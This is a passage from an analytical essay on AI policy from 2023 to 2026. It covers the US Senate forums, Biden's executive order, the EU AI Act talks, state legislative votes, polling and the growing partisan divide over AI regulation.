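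Omaar compared the danger with the chance that physicists would create a black hole in a particle accelerator. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she urged policymakers to stay "clear-eyed in the face of grandiose, uncertain claims". The guests also discussed whether companies were stirring up alarm to keep out competitors, and attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected that theory.

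In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer mentioned the pause letter and asked what guardrails, "if any", the country needed against long-term harm. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said "we must create and enforce guardrails" against both bias and long-term risks. His staff may have drafted both texts beforehand, so they are poor evidence that two hours of argument changed his mind. He also called alignment research "key to decreasing existential risk" and wanted the government to support it.

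At the national security forum later that day, Schumer mentioned China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words. In May 2024, the hosts published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI innovation outside defence. They left most of the rules for the Senate's committees to write.

### What the executive order covered

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. ITPro Today contrasted his attention to "tangible problems", such as bias and lost jobs, with Sunak's warnings about losing control of AI. The contrast fits their speeches better than it fits the order, which covered both kinds of risk.

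The order's main rules for frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft and hand over the results of their safety tests. In May, Altman had told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training would be the easiest to set, though he preferred one based on what a model could do. The order used a computing threshold, together with a definition that mentioned dangerous abilities, including one Bostrom had feared, evading human control through deception.

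Biden also told agencies that fund biological research to help prevent people from using AI to engineer dangerous organisms. This addressed the concerns of both people worried about extinction and officials who worried about terrorism but had no opinion on superintelligence.

To address present harms, Biden told the housing department to explain how discrimination law applied to tenant-screening software, and the labour department to advise federal contractors on fair hiring with AI. Other sections of his executive order dealt with privacy, fraud and the use of AI by courts and police. These were mostly instructions to civil servants, while the reporting rule bound companies directly, as O'Sullivan pointed out. But landlords already had to obey housing law, so guidance could have some force without creating a new duty. The housing department published its guidance in May 2024.

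Few companies had to report anything at first. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 well below the threshold, so the order applied mainly to the next generation of models. A later president could also cancel the order without Congress's approval, as Trump did in January 2025.

### How chatbots got into the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal regulated AI according to how it was used. It banned a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for risky ones, such as hiring and policing. Most other uses faced few duties or none. This approach suited software built for one job, but a general-purpose model had no obvious place in it because the same model could write poems or rank job applicants.

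Some people were already worried about the gap in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose systems. Others wanted this too, but the institute is one of the clearest cases of a group that was funded during the earlier dispute and had a proposal ready before ChatGPT. That November, the Slovenian government, which was chairing talks among the member states, wrote the first draft article on such systems and mostly exempted them. French and Czech officials later drafted actual duties. The member states agreed their version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither the chatbot nor the letters of 2023 can explain how general-purpose AI first entered the law.

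The pause letter may have influenced the European Parliament's decision to go further in regulating AI. In April 2023 twelve members working on the AI Act, including Tudorache, published a reply to the letter. They found parts of it alarmist, but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for foundation models. In June the Parliament voted for rules that would require developers to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Developers of generative systems would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train them. The reply is better evidence of influence than most of the surviving evidence from Washington, because members drafting the law cited the letter and then added clauses on its subject. However, ChatGPT had given them another reason to add the clauses, which covered much more than the risk of losing control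 of AI.

Companies were arguing about those clauses by the summer. In its *AI Act Trilogue Recommendations* (2023), Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, agreed that a business putting a harmless general system to a risky use should become responsible for it. Lewiatan also preferred the Parliament's wording on pre-trained models with a narrow range of applications.

On 13 September, the day of Schumer's first forum, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the warnings their most prominent platform in Europe. Her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", without mentioning that other experts disagreed. She also proposed a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the climate panel, a model Coons had suggested at the May hearing. Sunak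 proposed a similar panel six weeks later.

Bareis and colleagues cite the speech as a sign that talk of catastrophe was influencing policy. But von der Leyen's requests were more ordinary than the quotation. She wanted lawmakers to finish the existing Act quickly, start-ups to get time on European supercomputers, and companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily until it took effect.

### The revolt of November 2023

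By the autumn, negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission were moving towards a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU economies, then objected. Their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), opposed both the tiers and any "un-tested norms" for foundation models.

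The three governments wanted what they called "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would publish a "model card" for each model, describing its abilities, limits and test results, and would follow codes of conduct. An official body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but they might follow if companies repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem.

They argued that the "inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", much as Montgomery had told the Senate. This was also the Act's original principle, so they could present themselves as defending the law. They wrote about Europe's place in the "global race of AI" and didn't cite LeCun or any disagreement over extinction. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications if it wanted to play in the "top AI league", according to DailyAI.

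France and Germany had new companies to protect. Mistral, in Paris, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, were building foundation models, so strict rules might now apply to domestic companies as well as American ones. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from domestic companies. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The sceptics may also have influenced the governments, since LeCun sat on the French government's committee on generative AI, but these commercial interests would explain the joint paper without him.

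On 28 November a group of other experts warned the German government that weakening or losing the Act over foundation models would be a "historic failure". Business groups argued the other side. DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a target of 75% by 2030.

The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, and negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to provide some documentation, with exceptions for freely available models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, reduce serious risks and report accidents. The three governments had favoured codes of practice as a way to protect their companies, and they got part of what they wanted, because developers could use a code to show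 that they were complying. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, to chair one of the groups drafting that code, as Bareis and colleagues report.

### An order and a law

| | US executive order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the strictest rules | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations |
| Main duties above the threshold | Report training, security and test results | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models and report accidents |
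| Maximum fine for developers | None set in the order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who could undo it | The next president | EU lawmakers, by passing another law |

The European threshold was ten times lower than the American one, and outside estimates put GPT-4 above it. The final version of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, lists models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the serious risks. The quoted phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration. By then, language from the dispute was passing between governments, which could adopt it without repeating the argument.

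Warnings about AI could influence legislation more easily in Brussels than in Washington in 2023 because the EU already had a bill close to completion. Parliament wanted to strengthen it, and the elections due in June 2024 set a deadline, so a warning could still change a clause. In Washington, somebody would have had to write the law, get it through both houses and settle old quarrels over agencies and lawsuits. Congress hadn't managed that even for privacy, on which there was no comparable scientific dispute. The difference was not simply that Europeans took the warnings more seriously. Senators probably heard more about extinction that year than most European ministers did, and Biden's officials wrote deception and loss of control into an executive order.

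The comparison can't show what would have happened without the dispute. The Commission would almost certainly have got its Act anyway, and the member states had already added general-purpose AI to it. But the stricter tier is harder to explain by European interests alone, because three powerful governments opposed it and lost. In the United States, the reporting rule is the measure most likely to have resulted from the warnings, though fear of biological weapons and rivalry with China could also have produced it.

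### Divided experts as an argument

None of the senators at the May hearing, and none of the three governments in November, cited disagreement among scientists as a reason to wait. They were cautious for other reasons: Kennedy worried that Congress didn't understand AI, Blumenthal that adversaries would get ahead, and the three governments that untested rules would hold back European companies. Omaar came closest to making the argument we would expect under the delay view, but she was a witness, and she objected more to uncertain claims than to a split among experts.

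Schumer treated the disagreement as a reason to invite every side. This was fair to the guests and probably useful to the few senators who kept attending, but it was slow. The forums ran for three months and ended on 6 December, two days before the European Union finished negotiating its AI law. The hosts asked the committees to start writing bills in earnest only after the forums were over. An official who sincerely wants to hear every side may therefore act no sooner than one who uses disagreement as an excuse for delay. There is little sign, though, that the Senate would have moved faster without the forums.

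## Whether the experts' dispute became a party dispute

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress and were planning their own AI bills, while President Trump continued to reject mandatory rules, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report. Colorado legislators had already split along party lines over AI in insurance in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the division in Washington may not mean that each party took over one side of the argument that Musk and Zuckerberg made famous.

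### State legislators before ChatGPT

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) use the Colorado vote as one of their cases in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They also emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

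Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal regulation to something softer, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for expanding government's own expertise in AI was also 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. The parties gave nearly the same answer about self-driving vehicles, but 51% of Democrats and only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

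The sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties. Legislators who answer questions about AI are probably also more interested in it than most legislators. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss. They concern the size of government and the police, which the parties disagreed about long before AI.

Jacobson and colleagues describe four possible triggers of partisanship: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue falls under, such as criminal justice or consumer protection. They looked for these triggers in laws that regulated AI, because the parties seemed most likely to fight over regulation.

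| Measure | What it did | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that rates defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who choose interviewees by AI alone report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
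| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor first wanted to require proof that the software was free of bias. A colleague denied that the racial bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called the worry theoretical. The sponsor then dropped the requirement and kept the transparency provisions, which nobody voted against. Bail insurers felt threatened by AI because they lose business when judges release defendants without bail, and reformers hoped that the software would lead judges to do so more often. The insurers' trade group had helped to draft the bill and to persuade Republicans to regulate the software.

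Ten insurance associations testified on one side of Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified on the other. No academics appeared. In 2022, six academics supported the state's bill to limit facial recognition, and only an industry association and Clearview AI, which sells the technology, opposed it. Some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for the 2022 bill. Jacobson and colleagues think the academics helped. This is plausible because both parties in the survey ranked academics second of seven groups worth hearing on ethical questions. But Republicans may simply have found the 2022 bill easier to accept because it restricted police and schools, not private business.

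Early AI bills often avoided the triggers of party conflict because neither party had a settled position, which let sponsors attach an issue to the most favorable policy area. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". The facial recognition bill, for example, covered schools as well as police, so it wasn't purely about crime. AI developers also had little experience of lobbying.

Some of the agreement was shallow. Democrats may have accepted a duty to notify job applicants as a first step towards stronger rules, and Republicans as a way to prevent them. The study covers only measures that passed, so it can't show how many bills failed because of party conflict.

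Legislators in these debates argued about race, trade secrets and the burden on business, and the disagreement between Bostrom and LeCun was irrelevant to these issues.

### Speeches by a politician without a party

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested how people respond when politicians start talking about AI. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician, who promised either to promote AI because it would create jobs, to protect workers because it would destroy them, or to do some of both. A control group read nothing. All respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

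| Statement | Share wanting politicians to intervene | Share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3.0 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. Only about 3% of the whole sample signed one, and about half of those chose the balanced petition. The pessimistic statement mostly affected optimists and the optimistic one mostly affected pessimists, which drew people towards the middle. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act and reduces polarisation, which gives parties little reason to campaign on it. They add that parties couldn't yet tell who would win or lose from the technology.

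Their conclusion about willingness to act is too broad. The pessimistic statement, the one closest to a warning, had no clear effect on signing. The other effects were about three points, and in a follow-up about two months later the statements no longer affected policy preferences. The bigger limitation is that the invented politician had no party. In Zaller's model, people take sides because they recognise whose signal they are hearing, so the experiment can't show what happens when Trump or Chuck Schumer makes the speech. The statements were also about jobs, so the results may not apply to statements about extinction.

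### What became of the 2023 measures

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement calling for AI free of "engineered social agendas". These objections were not about extinction risk. Biden's order had combined a reporting rule for frontier models with sections on bias and civil rights, and those sections may have done more to make the order a partisan issue than anything Hinton or Bengio had said.

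The summits and the government safety institutes changed too. France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it an AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", as Jacobson and colleagues note. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. Days later Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

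A centre-left government and a Republican one both dropped the word "safety" within about four months of each other. Republican hostility to safety researchers can't explain the British decision, but a wish for investment and a closer relationship with Washington might. Both bodies continued to test models.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Critics who feared that frontier models would draw attention away from present harms had some reason to complain, although the Commission said it wanted to simplify regulation and help European companies compete.

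### Sacks and the "doomers"

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, has most clearly connected the experts' dispute to the party dispute. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that rich donors had funded with $1 billion. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and had traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a few donors in effective altruism. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, which had funded AI safety work since 2015.

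Others had made similar accusations before Sacks. ITIF mocked alarmists in 2015, and in 2023 Ng accused large companies of spreading fear to hold back competitors. Unlike them, Sacks worked in the White House, and he directed his accusation at named donors.

Sacks's evidence doesn't support his charge that billionaire donors paid to change the public's mind about AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll shows that Americans are more suspicious of AI, but not why. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't what the billionaires talk about. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested six themes on Americans, extinction scored lowest, which suggests that Adelstein was right. Sacks also made the charge ten months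 after Trump had revoked Biden's order, so it can't have been the reason for the revocation.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off new calls for regulation. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Some heads of AI companies were by then asking to slow down so that regulation could catch up, but Trump objected that a slowdown would benefit China. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, called the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley an "unlikely marriage of convenience" that had lasted remarkably well.

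### Disagreement inside the parties

Many Republicans have opposed Trump on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, helped lead the effort. She wanted to protect children and musicians, and her state had a law against unauthorised copies of performers' voices. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court instead. Republicans in Congress still hoped to override those laws, but *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the midterm elections had upended their plans.

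Democrats want AI legislation but disagree on how strict it should be. Representative Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for a new regulator. Zoe Lofgren, who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and hopes to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (AsiaOne). Schumer says his priority is protecting consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, a problem that rarely came up in the dispute of 2014–2023.

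The main bill on frontier models in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, came from Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects that a tougher bill will pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and less power to override state laws. He thinks Trump might sign it. But Reuters reported that any such law was unlikely to be enacted while Trump was president, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

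### Two networks, each funding both parties

Some of the people in the old dispute now pay for rival election campaigns. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife have also been major donors. Public First favours stricter safeguards and gets substantial support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, which suggests that their donors don't think the parties have settled on opposite sides yet.

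AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, but this includes cryptocurrency groups, which spent most of it.

The biggest fight was within the Democratic Party. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores in a New York primary because he had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

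Most of the Republicans whom either network supported lost, but so did many other Republicans. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a count of at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats changing hands. The results are therefore poor evidence of what voters thought about AI safety. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races, while *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives anger about data centres a larger role. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

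### What voters think

Voters are less divided than the president and the new Congress are. The figures below come from YouGov (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% | YouGov, May–June 2026 |
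| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | Not reported | About 50% | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The gap between the parties on AI's speed was 5 points in early June and about 25 in late September. In between, Sacks and Trump had told their supporters that the alarm was overblown, so a wider gap is what one would expect if Republican voters were following their lead. But different pollsters ran the two surveys with different questions, which alone could account for much of the change. One organisation would have to repeat the same question to show whether opinion had shifted.

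The AP-NORC poll also found that most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Politico poll the same month, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Voters thus seem to disagree more about China than about the danger of AI.

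Neither party has convinced the public that it can handle AI. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. Pollsters rarely disagree about which party has the advantage when voters firmly associate an issue with one party.

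### The same dispute in other countries

If the experts' dispute alone could divide parties, it should also have divided them in other countries where people followed it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries supported regulation, and support did not differ significantly between left and right. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive. The result on ideology pools all seven countries, so it could hide a modest divide in the United States.

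*Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) analysed 6,421 statements about AI and found that German parties mostly emphasised different subjects. The governing parties stressed those in the national AI strategy, while the opposition raised others. This disagreement about what AI policy should cover is quite different from parties voting against each other on extinction risk.

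In Britain, where politicians had heard as much about Hinton and LeCun's disagreement as American ones had, the warnings have won support from several parties. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers had backed a campaign by the non-profit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. The campaign's main obstacle was the government's caution, since Labour had promised rules of this kind in its 2024 manifesto but hadn't introduced a bill.

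### Where the party lines came from

The leading figures in the dispute did not divide by party according to how worried they were about AI. Musk, who warned about AI in 2014, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Gates, who had shared Musk's concern, reportedly gave $50 million to a group supporting Kamala Harris. Andreessen and LeCun both dismissed the danger, but Andreessen endorsed Trump, while LeCun has been one of Trump's harshest critics among scientists.

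The camps have also kept shifting. Brockman helped found OpenAI, which made safety one of its aims, and now helps fund a campaign for light regulation. The extinction statement that the heads of three leading laboratories signed in 2023 contained no call to slow down, but Ortutay and Sanders reported that by September 2026 some leaders of such companies were asking for a slowdown.

Ordinary disagreements over regulation and business explain more of the party divide than the experts' dispute does. Colorado's party-line vote in 2021 concerned discrimination and the cost to insurers. Republicans attacked Biden's order for burdening innovation and for its supposed left-wing ideas, and Trump's main argument against a slowdown concerns China. American politicians could have taken all of these positions without Bostrom's writing. The positions also fit the survey of state legislators, in which the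 parties agreed that AI was risky but disagreed about what government should do.

Sacks still took the word "doomer" from the experts' dispute, along with a set of organisations to attack and an accusation that others had already made. The dispute also produced some of the donors on both sides of the 2026 campaign. The two explanations overlap in people such as Andreessen, who argued that the danger was imaginary and whose firm stood to lose money from regulation. When he endorsed Trump, he complained about Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency, and about a proposed tax on unrealised investment gains. He would probably have objected to the last two whatever he thought of superintelligence.
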